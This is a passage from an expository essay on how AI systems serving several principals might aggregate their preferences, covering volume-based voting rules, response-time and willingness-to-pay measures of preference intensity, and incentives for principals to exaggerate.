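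Ana and Ben each make up half of the group, so each can block any lottery that they rank above less than half of the triangle. Together they can block anything that isn't Pareto optimal. B is not in the core, because Ben ranks it above only 40% of the triangle. As ε shrinks to zero, the lotteries left in the core are those that pick B with a probability between about 85% and 91% and C otherwise.

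The number of people who share a preference affects the outcome under this rule. With nine people like Ana and one like Ben, Ben can veto only his worst tenth of the triangle. The core then contains mixtures of A and B that give B a probability between 50% and 58%. Ben's expected utility from these mixtures is between 2.0 and 2.3, compared with about 1.3 under the Nash rule.

The core is never empty. Alamdari and colleagues take the proof from work by Chaudhury, Murhekar and others on federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. The n principals take turns cutting away the remaining policies they like least, each removing slightly less than 1/n of the total volume. A binary search finds where to make each cut, with a volume estimate at each step. Together the n cuts remove less than the whole polytope, so some policies always remain.

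However, the order of the turns matters. If Ana cuts first, Ben's cut removes nearly everything she left, and the result is at the 85% end of the core, the end he prefers. If Ben cuts first, the result is at the 91% end.

How much to protect minorities is also a choice. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) studies a family of rules with a parameter that trades majority power against minority protection, with the proportional veto core at one end. The paper mentions wind farm siting and spent nuclear fuel management among the applications of Moulin's idea.

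### Quantile fairness

A policy is *q-quantile fair* if every principal ranks it above at least a share q of the volume. The idea comes from the problem of dividing items that can't be split. For n people, *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) compares what each person receives with a random bundle that contains each item with probability 1/n.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy is always q-quantile fair with q = 1/e, or about 37%, however many principals there are and whatever they want. The policy that achieves this is the *centroid* of the polytope, the average of all its points. The policies that Ana likes no better than the centroid lie on one side of a flat cut through it. In 1960 the mathematician Branko Grünbaum showed that such a cut, through a convex shape with d dimensions, always leaves at least

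(d / (d + 1))ᵈ

of the volume on each side. This is 1/2 for a line and 4/9 for a triangle, and it falls towards 1/e as the number of dimensions grows. The same argument works for Ben and for everyone else, so the centroid satisfies all of them at once.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose there are ℓ actions and ℓ principals, and each principal only wants to avoid a different action. Any lottery gives at least one action a probability of 1/ℓ or more. The principal who dislikes that action ranks the lottery above at most (1 − 1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1) of the volume, which approaches 1/e when ℓ is large. (In the published proof, each principal wants to *get* a different action. An equal lottery then ranks above about 63% of the volume for everybody, so the rewards in that example need to be reversed.)

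When the paper appeared, its guarantee for policies was twice the best one known for indivisible items, which was 1/(2e) and depended on an unproved conjecture in combinatorics. In *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible*, Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026) have since raised the guarantee for items to 1/e, matching the guarantee for policies, but their result still depends on the conjecture, while the one for policies does not. They also prove an unconditional guarantee for items against a weaker benchmark, in which the random bundle contains far fewer items.

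The centroid doesn't depend on what people want, so it can be a poor choice. For Ana and Ben, it is an equal chance of A, B and C, worth 5.7 to her and 4.7 to him. Both would prefer an 85% chance of B and a 15% chance of C. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the policy with the highest possible q, which they call *max-quantile*. For a trial value of q, the algorithm finds the return each principal needs to rank a policy above that share of the volume. A linear program then checks whether any policy gives every principal their required return, and a binary search raises or lowers q.

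For Ana and Ben, the highest q is about 54%. The assistant picks B with probability 88% and C with probability 12%, whatever unit or zero the learning system used for either person's utility. This is the max-min rule with ranks in place of rewards, so it ignores group size, and nine people like Ana and one like Ben would get the same lottery.

Max-quantile still treats Ana and Ben as equally well off when each ranks a policy above 54% of the volume. This is an interpersonal comparison, even though it doesn't require the learned scales. Like range normalisation, the rule treats mild and intense preferences alike.

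### Approval voting and Borda count

Under *approval voting*, each principal approves of some of the options, and the option with the most approvals wins. In the volume version, a principal approves of any policy that ranks above at least a share α of the polytope. If α is 1/e or less, then by the centroid argument there is a policy that everyone approves of. If α is 1, principals approve only of their ideal policies, and the rule becomes *plurality*, the usual system of voting for one favourite.

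Plurality is very hard to compute here, although it is easy to count in an ordinary election. Alamdari and colleagues prove this with a network whose nodes are the principals. For each link, there is a state in which the system must favour one of the two linked principals. A principal approves of a policy only if it favours them in all of their states, so two linked principals can never both approve. Finding the policy with the most approvals is therefore the same as finding the largest set of nodes with no links between them. No efficient algorithm can even roughly approximate that maximum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

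A separate proof shows that finding the exact winner is also hard when α is above 7/8. Neither result covers values between 1/e and 7/8. In practice, Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for linear problems in which some variables must be 0 or 1. They need only one such variable per principal, to record whether that person approves.

The Borda version adds up the principals' ranks and picks the policy with the highest total. For Ana and Ben, B scores 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, A and C score 1 each, and no mixture does better than B. Pooled reward models also follow a Borda count, but that count compares each response with whichever responses the developers sampled, while this one compares each policy with policies spread evenly over the polytope.

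Nobody has shown whether the Borda winner is hard to compute, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect it is. As a principal's return rises, the rank rises at an increasing rate up to the most common return and at a decreasing rate after that. If the winning policy gives every principal more than their most common return, standard convex optimisation methods find it approximately. Otherwise, another mixed-integer program gives an approximation, this one with many 0-or-1 variables for each principal.

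If every principal ranks a max-quantile policy above a share q of the volume, its Borda total is at least q times the number of principals. No policy can score more than 1 per principal, so the max-quantile policy gets at least a fraction q of the best possible total. This guarantee is weak when q is near 1/e, but for Ana and Ben the max-quantile lottery scores 1.08 out of a maximum of 1.1.

### The warehouse experiment

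Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation of five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or in the middle of an incident. An inspector can monitor at most one warehouse per step, which returns it to normal. An unmonitored warehouse moves from normal to risky, and from risky to an incident, with a fixed probability between 50% and 80% per step. This gives 3⁵ = 243 states and six actions, including doing nothing.

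Each principal cares about certain warehouses. A principal loses 1 point whenever the inspector monitors anything, and incurs a penalty for every step in which a warehouse they care about has an unmonitored incident. The basic penalty is between 100 and 250 points, depending on the warehouse.

The researchers then multiplied each principal's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of principals, to represent learned rewards with arbitrary units. With ten principals, one principal's penalties could be up to 40 times as large as another's for the same concern.

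The table gives averages over ten random versions of each scenario. The researchers range-normalised each principal's returns before scoring. The *Gini index* measures inequality, so lower is better, and higher Nash welfare is better.

| Rule | Gini, five principals with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, ten principals with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (highest sum) | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
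| Egalitarian (max-min) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used the unscaled rewards and did badly. Every reward in this simulation is a cost, so someone with a large multiplier seems to suffer more from each incident and to be worse off overall. Both rules therefore favour that person. The utilitarian policy almost ignored one of the principals. With five principals, Borda and max-quantile performed about equally. With ten, max-quantile produced less inequality and Borda had higher Nash welfare, but the difference in Nash welfare wasn't large compared with the standard errors of about 0.025. Approval voting with α at 80% or 90% produced more inequality than Borda but less than the egalitarian or utilitarian rule. Alamdari and colleagues report that plurality served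 one principal perfectly and ignored nearly all the others.

This is good evidence that adding or comparing rewards with arbitrary units can do real damage, but it is weaker evidence for using volume. The experiment does not compare volume with a sum or a max-min rule applied to range-normalised returns, and normalising would also have removed the random multipliers. Since the scoring used range-normalised returns, I expect a normalised max-min rule would do about as well as max-quantile on equality.

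The ranks were also estimates, which the researchers obtained by drawing 500,000 random policies and fitting a smooth curve to each principal's returns. They don't specify how they drew the policies, which matters because choosing action probabilities uniformly in each state does not spread the policies uniformly over the polytope. Drawing and evaluating the policies took up to two hours for each version on 20 parallel processes. Every rule then finished in under ten minutes.

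### Breaking ties

Volume rules often produce more than one winner. Suppose Ana and Ben use approval voting with α at 80%. No lottery ranks above 54% for both of them, so none gets two approvals, and every lottery that either of them approves of ties for first with one.

Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the tied policy with the highest sum of returns, which guarantees Pareto optimality. With the original numbers, that policy is a lottery, B with probability 82% and A otherwise, which Ana approves of and Ben doesn't. Tripling Ben's utilities changes the choice to C. The tie-break therefore reintroduces a dependence on the utilities' arbitrary scales, which here determines whether Ana or Ben gets their way.

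The paper range-normalises each principal's returns before adding them, so tripling one principal's returns has no effect. But the decision between Ana and Ben then depends on the exchange rate that range normalisation sets. If the designer instead equalised the gap between the average and the worst option, C would win.

Max-quantile has the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Only one lottery reaches the highest q for Ana and Ben, but in a larger problem many policies may reach it and still differ a lot in what they give the better-placed principals. A designer who wants to avoid summing returns could maximize the lowest rank first, then the second lowest, and so on.

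### Listing an action twice

Suppose the assistant can only do X or Y, and Ana wants X while Ben wants Y. The polytope is a line segment, and max-quantile chooses each action half the time. Now suppose the engineers list Y twice, perhaps because the assistant can do it with either of two identical buttons. The polytope becomes a triangle with two of its three corners at Y. Ana ranks a lottery that chooses X with probability x above a fraction 1 − (1 − x)² of the triangle, and Ben ranks it above a fraction (1 − x)². These fractions are equal when x is about 29%, so max-quantile now chooses X about 29% of the time.

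With k copies of Y, the probability of X is 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is about 7% for ten copies, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The extra copies make policies with a lot of Y more common in the polytope, so Ben has more of them to compare with and is harder to satisfy. The proportional veto core moves in the same way.

The same thing happens in the original example, and adding the unpopular option D (−20 for Ana, 3 for Ben) has a similar effect:

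| Options listed | Max-quantile picks | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B (88%) or C (12%) | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| A, B, C and a second copy of C | B (63%) or C (37%) | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| A, B, C, D | B (66%) or C (34%) | 4.6 | 6.0 |

As under range normalisation, D reduces Ana's influence because nearly everything looks good to her in comparison. Exact duplicates don't affect range normalisation, though, so the volume method is more fragile in this respect.

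Engineers can merge two actions that have identical consequences and identical rewards for everyone, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. For pooled reward models, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) handles them by weighting each response according to the space around it. For instance, if three responses are points at corners of a square, their weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a fourth point close to the third corner splits that corner's weight between the two points and lowers the other weights only slightly, to 34% and 24%.

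In a test by Procaccia and colleagues, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and also acted as annotators with different tastes. With the ordinary fit, romance scored highest at first, but art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions. With the weighted fit, adding the near-copies barely changed the scores. The researchers present this as an illustration and don't claim to know how common the problem is.

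Their theorem concerns the scores of a single reward model, so it doesn't cover volumes of policies. A designer could borrow the idea by giving near-identical actions a single share of the volume to split, but would have to choose a similarity measure for actions and a boundary for the space of possible actions. Both choices would affect how much influence Ana and Ben have.

Another possible repair is to measure volume among the combinations of returns that the principals can get, instead of among the policies. Ana's and Ben's expected utilities from all lotteries over A, B and C fill a triangle, and listing C twice doesn't change it. Changing Ben's unit stretches the triangle in one direction but doesn't change any region's share of the area, and the centroid argument still guarantees everyone at least 1/e. But Ana's rank for a policy would then depend on what the other principals want.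 Adding D would also still affect the ranks, because it gives the shape a new corner.

### Volumes and language models

The volume method doesn't carry over to language models in its original form. Each state would be an unfinished text, and each action would be the next token (a word or part of a word). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token responses. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of principals, states and actions requires better algorithms.

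A second difficulty, which faster computers wouldn't remove, is that when there are many options, almost all of the volume consists of lotteries that spread their probability widely. Suppose there are 1,000 sensible responses and Ana likes half of them. A random lottery nearly always gives her one she likes between 47% and 53% of the time, and a lottery that does so 55% of the time ranks above 99.9% of the volume. Ana would much prefer a policy that gives her a response she likes 100% of the time to one that does so 60% of the time, but a sample of 500,000 policies would put both at the very top. If the options include every possible string of words, any policy that writes coherent sentences beats practically all the alternatives for everybody.

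In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) keep the veto core but replace volume with the probability that a language model produces a given text. They want to help systems such as the Habermas machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might agree on. A coalition of 30% can then block a statement if all its members prefer a set of alternatives that the model produces with probability greater than 70% plus a small tolerance.

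The algorithm avoids computing volumes by sampling statements from the model. It then repeatedly picks a random voter and deletes the remaining statement that this voter likes least. The last statement left is in the core, up to the tolerance, with high probability. The number of samples needed for this guarantee doesn't depend on the number of voters, but it is large. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10,800 statements, so the early voters would have to find their least favourite among thousands.

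Much smaller samples worked in simulations. Chooi and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 voters with different backgrounds, then ran each voting rule on 20 of the voters and 20 of their 100 statements. They scored each winner by the smallest tolerance that would put it in the core for the full set. On abortion, winners under a veto rule similar to their algorithm averaged 0.0008, compared with 0.011 for the Schulze rule that the Habermas machine uses, 0.061 for a random statement and 0.087 for plurality. However, the method chooses one finished text for a group and doesn't train a policy that answers many different prompts.

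Chooi and colleagues think that frequency should count, so they don't try to make the result independent of duplicates. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a rule that treats all the neutral summaries as one option will choose the insult. Under the veto core, the minority can block the insult because the model so rarely produces it.

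That works only if the distribution of statements the model generates is a fair standard. When voters split evenly between two statements, the one the model writes more often wins, as long as the margin is larger than the tolerance. The choice of model or prompt can therefore decide the outcome. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model without preference training, or asking a model to write from the point of view of a randomly chosen voter.

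They also consider making each option's probability proportional to the total utility it gives, after rescaling every voter's utilities to the same total. The probabilities would then depend again on each utility's arbitrary zero. On the original numbers, A, B and C would have probabilities of 29%, 35% and 36%. Adding 10 to each of Ben's utilities would not change his preferences, but it would cut C's probability to 23%.

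## Measuring intensity with response times and money

Every rule so far uses data that don't fix the unit of each person's utility. One recent proposal is to also record how long each annotator takes to choose, and another is to ask how much they would pay for the better response. Both measures give evidence of how strongly a person prefers one option to another. But adding up Ana's and Ben's answers still requires an assumption about how one person's seconds or dollars compare with the other's.

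### The drift-diffusion model

People usually answer easy questions faster than hard ones. Psychologists have found this when people judge which of two numbers is larger and when they choose between colours. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this pattern to infer preferences between options a person was never asked to compare. If Ana picks A over C quickly but takes longer to pick A over B, then B is probably closer to A in her view, so she prefers B to C. Because her times vary, the comparison uses a percentile of them. If she picks A over B 80% of the time and the noise in her choices is symmetric, this is the 25th percentile of her times for choosing A.

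The *drift-diffusion model* describes the process behind such choices. A person weighing x against y accumulates evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a rate v but also moves up and down at random. The person chooses x when the total reaches a threshold b, and y when it reaches −b. The drift v stands for the utility difference between x and y, and b stands for caution. If the random movement has a standard size of 1, then

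P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·b·v))

average response time = (b/v)·tanh(b·v)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β equal to 2b. Choices depend only on the product of b and v, but response times can separate caution from intensity because b and v affect them differently.

Suppose 10 points of utility correspond to a drift of 1. Ben's 6-point preference for C over B then gives a drift of 0.6. The table shows four versions of Ben.

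| Ben | Drift | Threshold | Noise | Prefers C to B | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 77% | 0.90 seconds |
| Cares three times as much | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 97% | 0.53 seconds |
| Is three times as cautious | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 97% | 4.7 seconds |
| Has a third of the noise and a third of the threshold | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 97% | 0.53 seconds |

The second and third versions make the same choices but have different response times. The second and fourth versions have the same choices and response times, because multiplying the drift, the threshold and the noise by the same number changes nothing observable. Response times therefore measure Ben's preferences in units of his own mental noise.

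### Recovering an average from anonymous answers

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this model in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* to estimate a population's average utility difference. Their method needs only one answer from each annotator, and the answers can be anonymous.

They count a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1, multiply each value by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. With a threshold of 1, the weight is about 4 for an answer that takes 0.2 seconds, about 1 at half a second, 0.16 at one second and 0.004 at two seconds.

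The weights are chosen so that each person's weighted answer equals their drift v on average. For a person with a given drift, the choice and the response time are statistically independent, so the average weighted answer is the average choice times the average weight. The average choice is tanh(b·v), so the average weight must be v/tanh(b·v). Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth function of time has this average for every v. Because this function recovers each person's drift on average, it also recovers the average drift over people.

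This solves the earlier example, in which 70% of users valued an option at 1, 30% valued it at −10, and 51.2% of answers favoured it. With β at 1, the threshold is 0.5. The majority takes 0.23 seconds to answer on average, and the minority takes 0.05 seconds. The majority's answers get an average weight of 2.16 but partly cancel out, leaving an average of 1. The minority's answers get an average weight of 10 and almost never cancel out. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, the true average.

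The weights depend on b, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest answers. Let L(λ) be the average of exp(−λt) over all response times t. When λ is large, only very fast answers contribute to L. Even a strong preference has little time to affect those, so how rare they are mostly reflects how far away the threshold is. The estimate is

b ≈ (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ)

Comparing two values of λ cancels the largest error that a single value would leave. The method raises λ slowly as data accumulates, from about 28 with ten thousand answers to about 51 with a million. The threshold estimate converges more slowly than the estimate of average preference.

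The theorem says that the estimated average converges to the true one under these conditions:

- *A shared process.* Everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same threshold and the same noise.
- *Few extreme preferences.* Utility differences have a limit, or very large ones are rare enough. A bell curve qualifies.
- *Clean times.* The recorded time contains only deliberation. A modified estimator allows a fixed delay that is the same for everybody.
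- *Known features.* When there are many options, each person's utility is a weighted sum of features that the engineers can measure. The pairs people see vary enough to separate the features, and don't depend on what those people want.

A developer who then picks the option with the highest estimated average achieves a distortion of 1 in the limit. With only one choice per user and no response times, the developer can't guarantee a distortion below K(β).

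### Tests of the response-time estimator

In the simplest simulation, Echenique and colleagues drew drifts with an average of 0.25 and set the threshold at 1.25. The comparison method used only choices but was given the true threshold. Its error stopped falling as the data grew from a thousand answers to a million. When drifts are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, its estimate of the average settles at about 0.22 instead of 0.25, because choices understate strong preferences. The response-time estimate kept improving and did almost as well as a version given the threshold. The pattern was the same with four features and up to ten million answers. But these simulations generated the data from the drift-diffusion model, so they couldn't show how the methods perform when people don't follow it.

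The test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people. Each choice was between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person, averaged the fitted models, and tried to recover the direction of that average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 answers, the response-time estimate was about 4 degrees off, and the choice-only estimate was between 6 and 7 degrees off.

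This is an improvement, though both estimates were already close. The target also isn't neutral, because separate fits give careful people more weight unless everyone has the same β. The test therefore assumes the comparability that a sceptic would question.

### Different thresholds, noise and reading speeds

Echenique and colleagues present measuring intensity as their way around Arrow's theorem. This depends on the shared threshold and noise, which make people's units comparable. Measuring each person's intensities separately wouldn't be enough, because Sen's theorem shows that the impossibility remains even when a rule can use them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues similarly recognise that requiring everyone's response times to follow a common class of functions mirrors the comparable units that utilitarianism needs. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which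 also learns rewards from response times, goes further and fixes every person's thresholds at plus and minus one half.

When people's thresholds differ, Echenique and colleagues prove that the basic form of their threshold estimate converges to the lowest threshold in the population. Suppose Ana's threshold is 1, Ben's is 3, and they supply equal numbers of answers. The estimator then uses 1 for both. Most of Ben's answers take several seconds, so the estimator gives them weights close to zero. His estimated preference for C over B is about 0.01 instead of 0.6, and A wins. Ben loses nearly all his influence by answering carefully, although careful answers increased his influence when engineers pooled choices.

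Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each observable group, such as people who use the same interface. This works if caution varies between the groups but not within them. If engineers can link each person's answers, they can go further and calibrate individually. Ben's average choice and average time on one repeated question give

b² = average time × artanh(average choice) / average choice

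where artanh reverses tanh. For the cautious Ben this is 4.73 × 1.8 / 0.947 = 9, so his threshold is 3. The correction costs the method its anonymity and assumes that Ben is equally cautious on other questions. It also leaves the fourth row of the table untouched, because no calibration of this kind can show whether Ben's noise is the same size as Ana's.

Reading time also distorts the weights. If Ben needs an extra half-second to read two responses, a half-second answer takes a full second, and its weight falls from 1 to 0.16. The modified estimator can remove a delay that is the same for everyone, but Echenique and colleagues leave varying delays for future work.

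*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that faster answers mean stronger preferences within one annotator's work. It ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed and trains a reward model to match the rankings. In simulations where annotators had different speeds, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with 61% to 83% as much data. A method that treated the same response time as the same preference strength for every annotator did worse than the ordinary fit.

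On real comparisons of chatbot responses, though, response time was nearly useless as a measure of how strongly people preferred one response. The data came from 227 crowdworkers, with four judgments of each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four as a stand-in for strength of preference. This agreement barely correlated with response time (−0.05 overall and −0.08 within annotators). Response time correlated much more strongly with the length of the text (0.47). On a benchmark for reward models, a model trained with response times scored 47.2, about the same as one trained with random rankings (47.7) and below the ordinary fit (52.6). Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the extra questions in the annotation form obscured the signal. They may be right, but developers would need cleaner timing data before relying on the method for long responses.

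### Why comparisons can't weigh one prompt against another

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) begins with a problem that arises even with one principal. Comparisons within each prompt don't show how much one prompt matters relative to another.

Suppose one prompt asks about a drug dose and another asks for a birthday message. Model M gives the better answer about the drug, and model N writes the better message. A developer who cares mostly about medical accuracy prefers M overall, while one who cares mostly about charm prefers N. Both agree on which response is better for each prompt, so their comparisons would be identical. An algorithm given only these comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so it chooses the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from such data, however much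 it is given.

In the paper's example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. If we count only wins, the second model beats the first by two to one.

The theorem covers only noise-free comparisons of definite responses to a single prompt, so it doesn't rule out every use of rankings. A developer could ask someone to choose between a better birthday message for certain and a 1% chance of a better answer about the drug. The person still only makes a choice, but enough choices of this kind determine a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery questions as a possible extension.

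The Bradley–Terry model is also exempt from the theorem because it uses the frequency of choices, but Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone would reject a response with an obvious spelling error or one with dangerous medical advice, so the model would score fixing the two problems about equally. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so frequency can't be measured.

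### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their alternative is to ask for *willingness to pay*, the most a labeler would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. If the price were any higher, the labeler would rather keep the money. Engineers then choose the reward function r that minimises the sum of

(r(better response) − r(worse response) − stated price)²

over all comparisons. The corresponding version of direct preference optimisation is called CDPO.

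Whitfill and Slocum prove that the method selects the most preferred model available if it has prices for every pair of responses to every prompt. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person. Another theorem shows that the method recovers r only up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and a constant that can differ for each prompt.

Using one multiplier for all prompts solves the problem of the drug dose and the birthday message. But each person has their own multiplier, and the theorem doesn't relate Ana's to Ben's. Whitfill and Slocum say in a footnote that they are optimising only the developer's preference and aren't facing a social choice problem.

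Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, does come from several people. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. The prices they stated were hypothetical, and they said that stating one added roughly 6% to 10% to the time for each judgment. On a small set labeled by several of them, they agreed about 67% of the time.

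The most direct test involved pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared and priced the individual responses, then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO was right 33% of the time. This is good evidence that people's prices help predict their own trade-offs.

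A second experiment replaced people with a reward model that supplied exact utility differences. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000, though human prices would be much noisier. The third used the real prices to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
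| The same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Only improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was less accurate on style but did better where the stakes were higher, which is the tradeoff its designers intended. Whitfill and Slocum describe the result in the last row as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost at least 94% of the time. They report no error bars for this experiment.

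### What a dollar is worth to each person

A stated price is a utility difference divided by the value of a dollar to the person who states it. Suppose that, on their original scales, a dollar is worth 1 point to Ana and 3 points to Ben, who has less money. Ana would pay $10 to get A instead of C, her worst option, and $7 to get B instead of C. Ben's worst option is A, and he would pay $1.33 to get B instead and $3.33 to get C. The totals are $10 for A, $8.33 for B and $3.33 for C, so A wins. This is the same as dividing Ben's utilities by three before adding them to Ana's.

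Ana would pay up to $3 to get A instead of B, and Ben would need $1.33 in compensation. If Ana actually paid Ben $2, both would be better off than with B, and nobody would have to compare their utilities. When the prices are only survey answers, choosing A leaves Ben worse off without compensation.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, on the grounds that rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. But once engineers pool the prices, this is variance normalisation over the comparisons each labeler happened to see, and no two labelers in the training data priced the same comparison. A labeler whose batch contained many serious errors would have a large standard deviation, so each dollar in their prices would count for less.

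Engineers could also weight dollars by income. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income and Ana earns three times as much as Ben, the engineers would triple Ben's prices. This gives the right answer only if both people value money according to the same formula.

Another correction gives everyone an equal budget of tokens to divide among all the decisions the assistant will make. Tokens have no other use, so wealth has no effect. Suppose Ana has 100 points at stake across all decisions and Ben has 50, and each has 10 points at stake in the choice among A, B and C. If both divide 100 tokens in proportion to their stakes, Ana puts 10 on this choice and Ben puts 20. Each of Ben's points then counts twice as much as each of Ana's, even though both divided their tokens honestly, because equal budgets treat everyone's total stakes as equal, as range normalisation over all decisions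 does.

CardinalPrefs also includes judgments made on a scale where a reference improvement counts as 1. This scale doesn't use money, but it assumes that the reference improvement matters equally to everybody. If the reference is correcting a spelling mistake, which is worth 2 points to Ana and half a point to Ben, each of Ben's points counts four times as much as each of Ana's.

| Correction | What Ana and Ben must have in common | Ben's multiplier | Choice |
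|---|---|---|---|
| None | The value of a dollar | 0.33 | A |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | The spread of their utilities over the options priced | 1.02 | B |
| Weighting by income | The formula relating income to the value of a dollar | 1 | B |
| Equal token budgets | The total at stake over all decisions | 2 | C |
| A reference improvement | The value of that improvement | 4 | C |

Personal calibration questions can improve the data without settling this choice. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) describes a survey in which people rate their life satisfaction on an 11-point scale, then move sliders to show how far apart they consider the points to be. The sliders can show that someone considers the step from 7 to 8 larger than the step from 5 to 6. The ends of the scale stay fixed, so the sliders can't show whether one person's 10 represents more satisfaction than another's.

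## Principals who gain by exaggerating

Surveys that ask people what an improvement is worth also rely on their honesty. If Ben never has to hand over the money, he can say he would pay $10 for C when his real limit is $3.33, and none of his choices among A, B and C would contradict him. Principals gain by overstating how strongly they prefer something when nobody can check, so the missing scale is an incentive problem as well as a measurement problem.

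If the assistant simply adds the reported utilities, Ben can report 0, 12 and 30 instead of 0, 4 and 10. The assistant then switches from B to C, which is worth 10 to him instead of 4. This report is arguably not a lie, because both sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Ana can respond by multiplying her own values by ten, which makes the totals 100, 82 and 30 and gets her A. Neither of them has a best report, because each can always exaggerate more than the other.

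Range normalisation removes the gain from inflating values, because Ben's become 0, 0.4 and 1 however much he multiplies them, and B wins. But he can still misstate the middle value. If he reports 0 for B, the totals are 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 1 for C. If the assistant breaks the tie between A and C with a coin toss, Ben's expected utility on his original scale rises from 4 to 5, while Ana's falls from 7 to 5. Any reported value for B below 0.3 has the same effect. Unlike tripling his values, this misrepresents his preferences, so someone who watched enough of his choices might catch him.

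### Gibbard's theorems

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that use no randomness, let people rank the options in any order, and can produce at least three different outcomes. Such a rule is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always gets their favourite outcome.

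Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which is either *unilateral* or *duple*. In a unilateral rule, one person chooses from a fixed menu and nobody else has any influence. A duple rule has at most two possible outcomes. The result therefore allows drawing a voter at random and adopting their favourite, or drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them.

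Asking for utilities or demonstrations instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard's theorems cover any procedure in which people act and an outcome follows, as long as their preferences can take any form and they care only about the outcome.

### Demonstrations that cost something

In an *assistance game*, a robot works for a person whose reward function it doesn't know. Both do well when that reward is high, so the person has good reason to teach the robot accurately. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies one robot working for several people with different reward functions. Each person then has a reason to mislead the robot at the others' expense.

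In their main model, each person first does some work for themselves, which earns them reward and shows the robot what they like. The robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Each person chooses the demonstration that maximises

s·(own reward from the demonstration) + (own expected reward from the robot's action)

where s is how much the demonstration matters to them compared with what the robot does later.

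If s is 0, Gibbard's theorem applies, and cheating can be easy. One common method fits a single reward function so that the robot's behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Ana spends 30% of her demonstration in the kitchen and Ben wants the robot to spend 60% of its time there. Ben should spend 90% of his demonstration in the kitchen, because the average of 30% and 90% is 60%. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration even in larger problems, so designers can't count on manipulation being too hard to work out. They compare this manipulation to what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

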